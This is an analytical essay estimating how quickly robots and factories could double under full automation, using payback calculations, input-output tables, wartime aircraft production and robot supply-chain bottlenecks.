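# How Fast Could Robots and Factories Double? Evidence from Industry, Wartime Production, Physics and Biology

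## What has to double, and how long a robot takes to pay for itself

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of very rapid growth in physical production, in which automated factories build more automated factories. The name comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The idea assumes full automation, meaning that AI and machines can do every mental and physical task involved in producing more machines. Among people who accept this assumption, estimates of how long the stock of robots and factories would take to double range from days to several years.

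The present economy grows far more slowly. World output rises by about 5% a year and population by about 1%, according to round figures that the interviewer Rob Wiblin used in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 conversation with the independent researcher Carl Shulman. Shulman argued that if a country builds more factories without adding workers, the extra machines are worth less because there are fewer people to run each one. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) says that "you cannot manufacture new workers" and gives this as the reason people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. Most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out capital (machines, factories, power plants and other long-lived things used in production), so it adds little to the total stock.

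Under full automation, robots and computer chips would do the work of people, and factories could add labour by making more of them, just as they make other capital. Growth would then depend on how quickly the whole stock of capital could produce a second stock like it.

The whole stock of machines and factories has to double. In *The Industrial Explosion*, the Forethought note that named the idea, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) doubt that any single robot will be able to copy itself. They expect a large array of machines in many factories, each making parts for other machines, which can replicate only as a group. The group includes mines, smelters, power stations, chip plants and machine-tool works. Robots could multiply for a while without the rest, because existing factories have spare capacity and some could switch from making other products, such as cars. Once that capacity is used up,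 making robots faster requires building more factories too.

### Growth rates, payback and three separate questions

A stock that grows at a steady rate g per year, compounding continuously, doubles every 0.69/g years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). At 5% a year it doubles in about 14 years, and at 69% it doubles in one. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman imagined machinery that doubles twelve times in a year, which multiplies the starting stock by 4,096. He meant this as an illustration of what a one-year head start in space might be worth, not as a forecast.

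Payback time is the time a machine takes to produce as much value, or as much of some input, as it took to build. A $100,000 machine that earns $100,000 a year after running costs has a payback time of one year. Doubling time is usually close to payback time. If an owner could immediately turn every dollar of income into identical machines that never wore out, the stock would double in 0.69 of the payback time. An owner with one machine who has to save up for the second needs the full payback time. Shulman and Forethought treat payback time and doubling time as roughly equal, which is a small error compared with the others in this kind of estimate.

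Amortisation means spreading the cost of a machine or building over the years it is used. A $1 billion factory with a ten-year life adds $100 million a year to the cost of its products.

Estimates of the doubling time can answer any of three questions:

- How long would the first doubling take from today's economy, which has few robots and many factories laid out for people?
- How fast could a mature automated economy grow with present production methods, once it had the right mix of industries?
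- How fast could any technology go?

"Several years", "one year" and "a few days" could each be the correct answer to a different question, which explains some of the apparent disagreement.

### Charging a factory to a single year

A robot's payback time can be estimated from what it could earn. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman said that a human factory worker can earn $50,000 a year. A robot that matched the best workers and never stopped might do a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work in a year. Some of the better industrial robots cost about $50,000, so the payback time would be a few months (two, if the work is worth $300,000 a year). In the 2024 interview, he estimated an even shorter payback time for AI chips. A $30,000 chip doing skilled work worth $100 an hour would pay for itself in 300 hours, or under two weeks.

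Patel pointed out that this was a financial return. Shulman agreed, said that financial and physical returns would diverge, and explained that he was using the financial return as a way to approach the physical one. His main correction concerns amortisation. A manufacturer today might use a factory for ten years and its equipment for five, and so charges only a fraction of their cost to each year's output. An economy that doubles in a year must build a complete second set of factories out of that year's production, however long the factories will last. Shulman estimated that this would raise capital costs about tenfold.

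Shulman's example from the chip industry shows the size of the effect. In 2022 TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. To recover that $100 billion from one year's sales, on top of its ordinary costs, it would need revenue of up to $170 billion, or prices about 2.4 times as high. A chip that pays for itself in 300 hours would then take 720 hours, which is still only a month. TSMC's suppliers would also have to double their factories, and would raise their prices to do it. Chips pay for themselves quickly enough to absorb much of this increase, but he conceded that the case for robots is less extreme.

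For robots, he relied on savings elsewhere. Makers would stop paying for human skill, larger-scale production would lower unit costs, and abundant AI labour would improve the designs and the supervision of the work. He thought these changes could cut costs tenfold or more, perhaps to $5,000 for a machine that now costs $50,000. A tenfold fall would roughly cancel the tenfold rise, so a robot would cost about what it does now and do work worth several times that amount each year. He concluded that, with robots of a broadly familiar kind, the doubling time would start at under a year and then shrink to months.

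The weak point is the tenfold saving, which Shulman judged plausible but did not derive. Davidson and Hadshar put human labour at very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. If that is right, free labour halves the cost, and the remaining factor of five has to come from scale and better design. Manufacturers do achieve falls of that size, but only by producing more. Davidson and Hadshar guess that each halving of a robot's cost will take between one and five doublings in the number of robots, and at that pace a fivefold fall takes between two and twelve doublings. The saving may well arrive, but an economy making its first large batches of robots would not have it yet, so "under a year" seems to me too strong for that stage.

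### Forethought's two estimates

In what they describe as a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar make an estimate by two methods. One repeats the payback calculation with different inputs. They imagine that humanoid robots as capable as people "drop from the sky tomorrow" at today's prices, with unlimited AI to direct them. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. They triple this because a robot works day and night, then double it because a robot would be more productive than the average worker, which gives $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots cost between $30,000 and $150,000. They assume a price of $100,000, so a robot would pay for itself in five months.

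Nearly all the uncertainty in the payback time comes from the price of the robot. The same calculation gives six weeks at the low end of the price range and seven and a half months at the high end. Binder also gets six weeks, assuming a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces labour at $30 an hour, which would cost about $260,000 a year. These prices are for robots that cannot yet do the work, so nobody really knows what one that can will cost.

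Davidson and Hadshar then make two corrections that lengthen the five-month figure. The first turns Shulman's point about amortisation into a rule that factory costs are multiplied by the amortisation period divided by the doubling time. With ten-year amortisation, a one-year doubling raises factory costs tenfold and a two-year doubling raises them fivefold. They argue that two years is affordable because a robot would produce six times as much in two years as in five months. But two years is 4.8 times as long as five months, so on their own comparison the extra output would only about cover the fivefold rise in costs.

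The comparison is harsh in another way, though, because factory costs are only part of a robot's price. Set the price at 1, so that a year's work is worth 2.4, and let s be the share of the price that pays for the factory. A doubling in T years is then just affordable when

2.4T = (1 − s) + 10s/T

T would be almost exactly two years if the factory accounted for the entire price, and about 1.1 years if it accounted for a fifth. It is hard to say which is closer to the truth. The prices of the robot's motors and chips include their makers' factory costs, and those factories have to double too, so s grows the further back one traces the supply chain.

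They also correct for how quickly factories can be built. A new factory usually takes one to two years to build, and doubling in five months would require building new ones within weeks, which would cost far more, if it were possible at all. Together the two corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then allow for cheaper labour. If half the cost of building robots is human mental work that AI would do almost for free, the doubling time halves, which gives their estimate of "about 1 year or less".

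Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on the second method, which estimates how fast existing capital produces value and doesn't require the price of a robot. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value, using about $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that value were new capital, the existing stock would take about two years to produce an amount equal to itself. They adjust this figure as follows.

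| Adjustment | Effect on the two-year figure |
|---|---|
| Complex factories often take over a year to build | Slightly longer, since determined builders have finished large ones in under a year |
| The ratio leaves out the cost of labour, very roughly half the total | Longer, though robots should cost less than people |
| Automated factories can run day and night | Shorter, and by more than the labour cost lengthens it |
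| Very capable AI manages the capital and the robots | Shorter, by a factor of two to four |

The result is again a year or less, but without the factor of two to four in the last row it would stay near two years. That factor comes from an earlier part of the note, where Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could make individual human workers twice as productive and whole firms three times as productive. They multiply these to get six, then lower the figure because new factories are hard to build quickly. But a gain from coaching human workers does not obviously carry over to a factory that has none, and the best firms may owe part of their lead to better equipment, which AI management would not supply by itself. The method also applies manufacturing's ratio to the whole economy, although the power stations that supply the factories need a lot of capital relative to their output.

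Both methods assume that the economy reinvests all its output. One author said so in a comment on the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, and added that doublings would take five times as long if people kept consuming 80% of output. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since a shortage of workers is much of the reason people reinvest so little now, but some consumption will surely continue.

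The note also contains several slips. Its summary table inverts both formulas for the doubling time, giving them as value added divided by capital and as the worker's wage divided by the cost of the robot, which would mean that a more expensive robot doubles faster. Those ratios are growth rates, and the doubling times are their inverses. The calculations in the text use the ratios correctly, so the results are unaffected. The manufacturing totals are given as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion, which must be trillions, but this doesn't change their ratio.

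The inconsistency in the conclusion matters more. The main text and the table put the initial doubling time at about a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". This comes just after a list of reasons to expect the shorter end of the range, including that goods in high demand, such as solar panels and electric cars, have doubled about every two years. Davidson and Hadshar may mean the first doubling from today's economy in one place and a mature automated economy in the other, but they do not say so. One to three years is a fair reading of their evidence.

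### Why prices are a poor guide to replication

A payback calculation uses two prices, and both come from an economy that is short of workers. The robot's work is worth $240,000 a year because people now pay that much for the equivalent human labour, but the same work will sell for less as robots multiply. The robot costs $100,000, or $30,000, because its makers can buy motors, bearings and chips from existing factories that also supply other customers.

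A single owner can rely on those prices. If a robot pays for itself in six weeks, its owner can then buy another without noticeably raising demand for bearings. But if every owner does this, the number of robots grows about 400-fold in a year, and robot makers need about 400 times as many bearings. They cannot buy that many at any price until someone has built the bearing plants and the steelworks and mines that supply them. Binder expects investors at this point to outbid one another for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first. Robots would then cost more and earn less, and the payback time would lengthen until it matched the time suppliers need to double their output.

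A robot can pay for itself much faster than the economy can double. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), a humanoid robot pays for itself in about six weeks and an AI server in about a week, but the economy that contains them takes about a year to double once the paper uses national input-output tables to account for everything else it needs. A short payback time means investors would want to build robots as fast as they could, but it puts almost no limit on how long the building takes.

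A more useful payback time would count physical inputs at every stage of production. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* defines a sector's payback time as the time its capital needs to produce enough output to replace itself, including inputs it receives indirectly through other sectors. Under that definition, every sector's payback time limits how fast the whole economy can grow, however profitable the robots are.

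## The whole supply chain: factories, mines and construction delays

Counting physical inputs at every stage of production requires a record of what each industry uses. National input-output tables come close, since they show what each industry buys from every other industry. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the latest full set of tables covers 2017. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

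In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder combines the 2017 tables with government figures on the machines and buildings each industry owns. He uses them to calculate the maximum growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand with given production methods if it reinvests everything. This rate applies to a mature automated economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many services and too few machine builders, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* covers the years it would take to shift to that mix.

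### From one industry to four hundred

Imagine an economy with a single industry, whose product serves both as raw material and as machinery. Each $1 of yearly output uses up $0.50 of materials and needs $0.50 of capital, which wears out at 10% a year. Paying for the materials leaves $0.50, or $1 a year for every dollar of capital. Replacing worn-out capital takes $0.10 of that dollar, and the rest can go into new capital:

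g = (1 − 0.5)/0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9 a year

At that rate the economy doubles in 0.77 years, or about nine months.

With many industries, each has its own list of materials and its own list of machines. Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. Then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The left side is everything the economy makes, and the right side is where it goes. Per dollar of an industry's output, A is the materials it uses, D is the replacements for its worn-out capital, and B is the stock of capital it needs. Nothing goes to households. The solution is a mix of industries x and a growth rate g for which output equals use for every product. In any other mix, some products pile up while others run short. With only one industry, A is 0.5, D is 0.05 and B is 0.5, so g is again 0.9.

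Binder solves this for 398 industries and adds two more, robots and computing, which replace human labour. He assumes that a $30,000 robot working almost nonstop does the work of four people. He also assumes that a server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can do the thinking of 130 people. For robot factories, he blends the recipes for machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment.

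| Use of equipment | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Growth rate if robots and computing cost ten times as much | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As at present | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.33 | 2.1 years |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.72 | 0.97 years | 0.42 | 1.7 years |
| Round the clock, with normal downtime | 0.79 | 0.88 years | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| Every hour of the week, no downtime | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 0.69 | 1.0 year |

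Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, against 1.1% today, and construction makes up almost 20%, against 4.7%. Robots and data centres together account for only about 2%.

In his article for a general audience, Binder says a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly, but in his own table it cuts the growth rate by about two-fifths in every row. Tenfold may also be too small an increase to test for computing, because the figure of 130 workers per server comes from an estimate of how much computation matches a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000. In a forum comment under the name djbinder, he accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, but he expected those costs to fall before long.

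The rates in the table also assume that people consume nothing. Binder's article estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That is twice a ten-month doubling time, so the estimate seems to leave out construction delays and depletion. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* includes both in its final table, where a standard economic model of saving gives a growth rate of 0.32 a year with round-the-clock operation, or a doubling in 2.2 years. Competition could push reinvestment up. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one reinvested only half its output, the other would be producing twice as much after two years.

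The result also holds outside the United States. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables and treating labour as free. The rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable. He found no reliable data for China but expects somewhat faster growth there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

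### Waiting for factories

The equation above treats a machine as useful the moment someone makes it. In practice there is a construction lag, the delay between committing materials to a factory or machine and its first output. Suppose that in the one-industry economy all new capital takes half a year to enter service. The capital that starts work today then came out of production half a year ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−0.5g). The growth rate now appears on both sides:

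g = 0.9e^(−0.5g)

The half-year delay cuts the growth rate from 0.9 to about 0.65 a year, so the doubling time rises from nine months to nearly thirteen. Delays matter more when the underlying economy grows faster. If capital were ten times as productive, growth without the delay would be 9 a year, but the same delay would limit it to about 2.5, less than four times the 0.65 rate.

Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, compared with the usual one to two years. The average lag between adding materials and opening a plant is about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually and the last ones go in shortly before it opens. Binder first tried one lag for all buildings and another for all equipment. With round-the-clock operation, lags of six months for buildings and five weeks for equipment lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.66 per year. Lags of two years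 for buildings and six months for equipment lower it to 0.46, which still means doubling in a year and a half.

In Part 3 of the series he gave each industry its own lags and got a growth rate of 0.68 a year, which means doubling in almost exactly one year. That figure assumes that AI eliminates all the time spent on permits and that every project matches the fastest construction yet demonstrated. It also ignores order backlogs. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers now wait years for one. Ignoring backlogs is right for a mature economy, which would have built enough transformer factories, but not for the first years of a boom.

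### Ores and metals

Rapid growth would force miners to mine poorer deposits. When the share of metal in the ore halves, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, although smelting costs hardly change. Binder uses this rule to estimate how much more mining capital each tonne would need as the economy grows. Dysprosium, in the last row, is a rare earth used in motor magnets.

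| Metal | Economy twice as large | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Copper | 1.4× | 2.0× | 3.3× |
| Nickel | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4.0× |
| Dysprosium | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× |

He groups zinc with copper, nickel and lead, which he estimates would need two to three times the present capital over the first several doublings. He estimates that poorer ores together would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Mining is about 1% of output, and a fast-growing economy mostly needs iron, which is plentiful.

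Copper is in the tightest supply of the common metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means mining roughly that much again. Growing the stock tenfold would take another 7.2 billion tonnes, but Binder puts the world's total copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, at 5 to 6 billion. In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the metal no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. A growing economy would therefore have to use something else long before its capital stock grew tenfold. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

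One reader roughly calculated that extracting gold and silver from common rock at the rate miners now produce them would cost more than the entire economy, and electronics makers need gold. Binder's sensitivity test raises the capital needed for iron, gold, silver and some other ores by up to 20 times, which lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.64, but this does not settle the question because common rock could cost far more than that. However, nobody would have to replace present production in full, since most gold goes into jewellery and bars, and the reader himself expected people to use less as the price rose.

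### Oil runs short first

Fuel is a harder problem than metal because people burn most of it. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building a second copy of today's capital stock would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including what people burn in the meantime. A capital stock five times today's would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, which is more than remains. At one doubling a year, the oil would run short in about two years.

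Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer, though burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate. A reader pointed out that companies already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel. Binder replied that his limit on oil applied only to today's production methods and that there were plenty of substitutes.

Mining is a small industry, but an increase in its capital needs could still slow growth because oil and gas make up most of its capital. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 a year. Replacing fossil fuels altogether would slow it further. Using cost projections for 2030, Binder estimates growth of 0.50 a year for an economy that runs on nuclear power and 0.45 for one that runs on solar panels with four hours of battery storage. At 2023 costs, the solar economy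 would grow at 0.37 a year, doubling in 1.9 years.

The reader who brought up liquid fuel also objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive. The solar figures are therefore too high for an economy that needs steady power from panels and batteries alone. Factories that could stop at night would need less storage.

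The final growth estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* does not fully reflect these results. With round-the-clock operation, it is 0.59 a year after delays and depletion, or a doubling in 1.2 years. Binder doubles the capital needs of all mining, which he says covers both poorer ores and a new electricity system. But this lowers growth only from 0.79 to 0.70, while his explicit models of a nuclear or solar grid lower it to 0.50 or 0.45. Applying similar delays to the solar case gives roughly 0.40, or a doubling in about 1.7 years. That is the better estimate for an economy that has given up fossil fuels but otherwise uses present methods.

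A very large solar build-out would also use up some rarer elements. Part 4 of the series lists the materials for a lightweight solar power system that engineers might develop later, with thin perovskite cells instead of silicon. The world now uses about 18 terawatts of power.

| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts (million tonnes) | Known reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves run out at about |
|---|---|---|---|
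| Caesium | 0.31 | 0.19 at most | 60 terawatts |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 terawatts |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 500 terawatts |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 terawatts |

Reserves of caesium and iodine would run out before world power had doubled twice, but reserves count only what miners can extract profitably today. Seawater holds a vast amount of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and Binder thinks that designs without caesium should be possible. He expects copper to run short only after solar panels cover most of the world's land, which would supply about 6,000 terawatts. This assumes that miners find and extract nearly all the copper that geologists think exists. Known reserves would cover less than a fifth of the copper needed.

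### Four to eight months without new inventions

All the estimates so far are based on the production methods of 2017, which companies chose when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. In Part 3, Binder asks how fast an automated economy could grow with a new selection of existing or historical methods. His central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

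The first change is to remove whatever exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. This raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88. Binder is more confident in this change than in any of the others.

The second is to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when interest rates are 5%. In an economy that doubles every year, that machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all of its working life. Binder's upper estimate of the gain is a little under 0.17 a year, about half of it from buildings. But Claude, Anthropic's AI model, guessed the limits on how far each type of equipment can shrink, with no measurements to support them.

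Binder also assumes that AI would bring average factories part of the way up to the standard of the best, which adds only a modest amount. He further assumes that industries would use more robot labour and less machinery. Robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage, so many industries could save capital by using more robots. The data on how readily companies replace machinery with labour come from small changes in wages, and Binder warns against taking the results too seriously when wages collapse. All four changes together give about 1.3 to 1.4 a year.

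Old input-output tables offer another way to estimate the gain from cheap labour. The US economy's maximum growth rate, calculated as if labour were free, has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with machinery. Binder compares a 1947 steel mill that has fifty workers with a 2017 mill that has five workers and far more equipment. When labour costs almost nothing, the older mill is the better investment. For each of the 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare, he used a computer to pick the best production recipe from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017.

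If the choice covers only goods that he can compare in physical units, such as tonnes of metal or kilowatt-hours, and offices are also excluded, growth reaches 1.12 a year, a doubling in just over seven months. The highest figures, 1.69 to 1.84, come from adding products compared by their inflation-adjusted value, better management and shorter-lived equipment. A dollar's worth of machinery from 1987 may not do the same job as a dollar's worth from 2017, so the slower end of the range has much better support.

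The bigger problem is energy. Binder did not recalculate depletion for the new mix of methods. A fourfold expansion would largely exhaust the oil, and at these speeds it would take eight to sixteen months. In the Part 4 calculation, an economy without offices that runs round the clock grows at 1.15 a year on the present energy mix. With electricity from present-day solar plants, it grows at only 0.48 a year and doubles in 1.4 years. It therefore looks as if an economy could double every four to eight months a few times on fossil fuels, but could continue at that pace only with much cheaper clean power.

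### What an average recipe can hide

These calculations assume full automation. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder from Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thought the calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

Even if automation is granted, the method assumes that each industry's average inputs per dollar of output in 2017 would stay the same at any scale. The thousandth new steel mill would use the same inputs per dollar as the average mill did that year. Larger volumes usually bring costs down, which would make growth faster than the estimate, while poorer sites and scarcer inputs would make it slower. Companies can also substitute other inputs when one becomes expensive, but Gosselin (2025), using the same family of American tables, found that industries differ meaningfully in how easily they can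 do this. A shortage would do the most damage in the industries with the least room to adjust, and the method cannot identify those industries because it keeps inputs per dollar of output fixed.

The tables list materials for 398 industries, but their data on how much capital each industry needs cover only about 70 broad groups. Binder gives every industry the average of its group, which treats a chip plant as needing as much capital per dollar of output as a computer assembly plant. Since the growth rate depends mainly on capital, this is probably the weakest part of the data. The calculated American growth rate was 0.54 with 45 industries and 0.61 with 398, but the two calculations also used different capital data, so comparing them reveals little about hidden shortages.

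Commenting as djbinder, he acknowledged that he might have missed a bottleneck in chip production because it was hidden within a larger sector. He doubted that it would matter in a mature economy, which could make up for long delays by giving the slow industry more capacity. A simple calculation supports this when the component is a small part of the total. Suppose a part accounts for 0.1% of all capital and takes three years to produce. At a growth rate of 0.7 a year, the delay multiplies its capital cost by about eight, to 0.8% of the total, which the economy could easily supply. A hidden component would slow a mature economy much more if its makers needed large amounts of it to expand their own production. In the first years of a boom, there would be no extra capacity, and even a minor part could hold up everything that contains it.

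## Building up from a small start: wartime aircraft and today's robots

The United States had a boom of this kind when it built an air force during the Second World War. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives American output as 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, so output doubled about every nine months. Official records allow a year-by-year comparison from 1940. The aircraft counts below come from the Army Air Forces' *Aircraft and Equipment*. The weights for 1940 and 1944 come from *The Production Record*, a chapter of the air force's official history. The weights for 1941 to 1943 are sums of monthly figures from Levenson (1944), *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry*.

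| Year | Military aircraft | Months to double, from previous year | Airframe weight (million pounds) | Months to double, from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | | 25 | |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 7.1 | 89 | 6.5 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 9.3 | 316 | 6.6 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 14 | 761 | 9.5 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 76 | 1,101 | 23 |

Weight is a better measure of output than the number of aircraft, because nearly half the aircraft built in 1940 and 1941 were trainers and heavy bombers became common only later. Output by weight rose 45-fold in four years, doubling about every nine months. By 1944 the industry had probably reached the size the government wanted, since it was meeting its schedules with 14% fewer workers than at its peak in late 1943.

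### How the aircraft makers grew

The factories grew more slowly than their output. *The Production Record* says floor space grew perhaps twelvefold between 1940 and 1944, or a doubling every 13 months. Some of that space belonged to subcontractors who had previously used it for other work. The firms that dealt directly with the government expanded their own space eight- or ninefold, doubling it about every 15 or 16 months.

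The workforce grew about sixteenfold over the same period. Levenson estimates that the industry employed no more than 100,000 people in January 1940 and about 2.1 million in late 1943. The official history credits new production techniques above everything else, but a sixteenfold increase in workers implies that output per worker only about tripled. The effects of the larger workforce and the new techniques are hard to separate because the techniques allowed companies to hire people who had never built an aircraft.

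Before the war, skilled mechanics assembled each aircraft and adjusted the parts to fit. Car makers used precision machine tools to make interchangeable parts, which less skilled workers could put together on a moving line. Aircraft companies adopted these methods, and the work went faster as they gained experience. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of labour to build a B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later.

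Buick, Chevrolet, Ford and other car companies also built aircraft engines designed by specialist firms, and car-industry managers eventually oversaw half of all engine workers. Many smaller suppliers avoided aircraft work until the government cut back civilian car production. The government spent almost $45 billion on the aircraft programme and financed many of the new factories.

Managers and engineers were harder to find than money. On average, each of the five leading airframe companies employed 3,500 people at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. According to a study cited in *The Production Record*, the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on how fast the expansion could go. Capable AI could relieve that shortage, but it would do less to shorten the time it takes to learn to make a difficult product at a new plant.

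Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan took roughly three years to go from groundbreaking to full output. Ford began building it in spring 1941, and the plant delivered 24 B-24 bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. Ford planned from the start to assemble the bombers much as it assembled cars, but it had great trouble adapting its methods to airframes and needed more help from aircraft companies than it had expected.

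Output of one product can double every year for a while in an economy that is growing much more slowly. American manufacturing as a whole only about doubled between 1940 and 1944, but the value of aircraft output rose 30-fold, from $552 million to $16.7 billion. Aircraft makers could grow much faster because they started small and took workers, materials and tools from the rest of the economy. Another 30-fold rise would have required $500 billion of aircraft a year, far more than the whole country produced.

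### A billion robots by weight

Shulman told Patel that robot makers could repeat the wartime conversion. They produce only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, while car makers produce more than 60 million cars. If car makers built the same mass of robots, he said, they could make a billion human-sized ones a year. His arithmetic is sound, since 60 million cars at about 1.5 tonnes each would allow 90 kilograms per robot. He expected AI to manage the conversion and to instruct inexperienced workers over phones and headsets, so that people could do the manual work until there were enough robots.

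But an estimate based on mass is generous. The car industry's revenue is a little over $2 trillion a year, or about $2,000 for each of a billion robots. At the $30,000 that Binder assumes for a robot, the same revenue would buy about 67 million. Shulman acknowledged that robots cost more per kilogram than cars and expected AI to eliminate most of the wage costs. If that halved the cost of a robot, the same revenue would buy about 130 million. That is still a very large number, but car plants cannot make all the parts that robots need.

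### What robot makers could produce

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates current robot production and looks for the parts that would run short. It assumes that people would still run the factories and leaves out any help from robots in building more robots, so its forecasts are slower than one would expect under full automation.

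| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average doubling time is about three years, but the markets behind it are very different. Humanoid production started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the machines for research or publicity. Factories have bought robotic arms in large numbers since the 1990s. Denain and Rivière consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable than the one for humanoids, because customers already use four-legged robots for inspection and security.

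Comparing growth before and after several past surges in demand gives an estimate of how much a sudden surge would speed up robot production. American fighter production, for example, went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose 1.4- to 2.2-fold. On this basis, a similar surge would shorten the doubling time to 5–8 months for four-legged robots and 10–16 months for the established types. The 16-month figure looks slightly low for robotic arms, since a 1.4-fold increase in their present yearly growth factor gives a doubling time of about 20 months.

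Output could not rise far above the current trend until new factories opened. Denain and Rivière expect a new factory to take six to nine months to open in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although American companies could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and up to 120,000 factory staff, far fewer than the 2.1 million people who built American aircraft in 1943.

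The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. In the design that Denain and Rivière used, six are planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million of that type a year. Even if robot makers bought every one, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times current production. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

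Reducers are easier to make than chips because they need neither clean rooms nor nanometre precision. Denain and Rivière think strong demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they would expect the world to make at least 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and they find 5 to 10 million plausible. They put production just before the surge at about 200,000 a year, so reaching the plausible range would mean production doubled every six to eight months. That is slightly faster than wartime aircraft output grew by weight, but production would still be at most a hundredth of Shulman's billion.

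An economy may not need a billion robots at first. If each robot does the work of four people, as Binder assumes, building 10 million a year would add the equivalent of 40 million workers each year. That is roughly three times the number of people who now work in American manufacturing. A shortage of factories and electricity would soon limit how much work the robots could do.

### Why the first doubling takes longer

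Binder models this stage in the second part of his series. He begins with a simple case in which investors build a fully automated economy alongside the existing one. They put a share s of today's yearly output into it, and it reinvests everything it produces, which makes its capital grow at a rate g. If an economy needs capital worth k years of output, the new one matches the old after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

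Suppose g is 0.6 a year and k is 3. If investors put in 13% of output, roughly what the United States now spends on buildings and equipment, total output doubles in 4.5 years. If they put in 0.1%, it takes 12.5 years. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only eight years because most of the new capital comes from the automated economy's own growth.

His fuller model divides the American economy into 71 industries and calculates the fastest route from today's mix to one suited to rapid growth. It limits each industry to what its installed equipment can produce and keeps consumption from falling below its present level. Output of machinery and basic metals doubles within months, because the country now makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity and other utilities take the longest, because they are already a large part of the economy, which leaves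 less slack to redirect, and because power stations need a lot of capital.

Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's physical size, since everything else needs energy. The table gives his results for equipment that runs continuously.

| Maximum share of output invested | Delay before new capital starts work | First doubling of utilities | Further time to the second doubling |
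|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | Six months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 30% | Six months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
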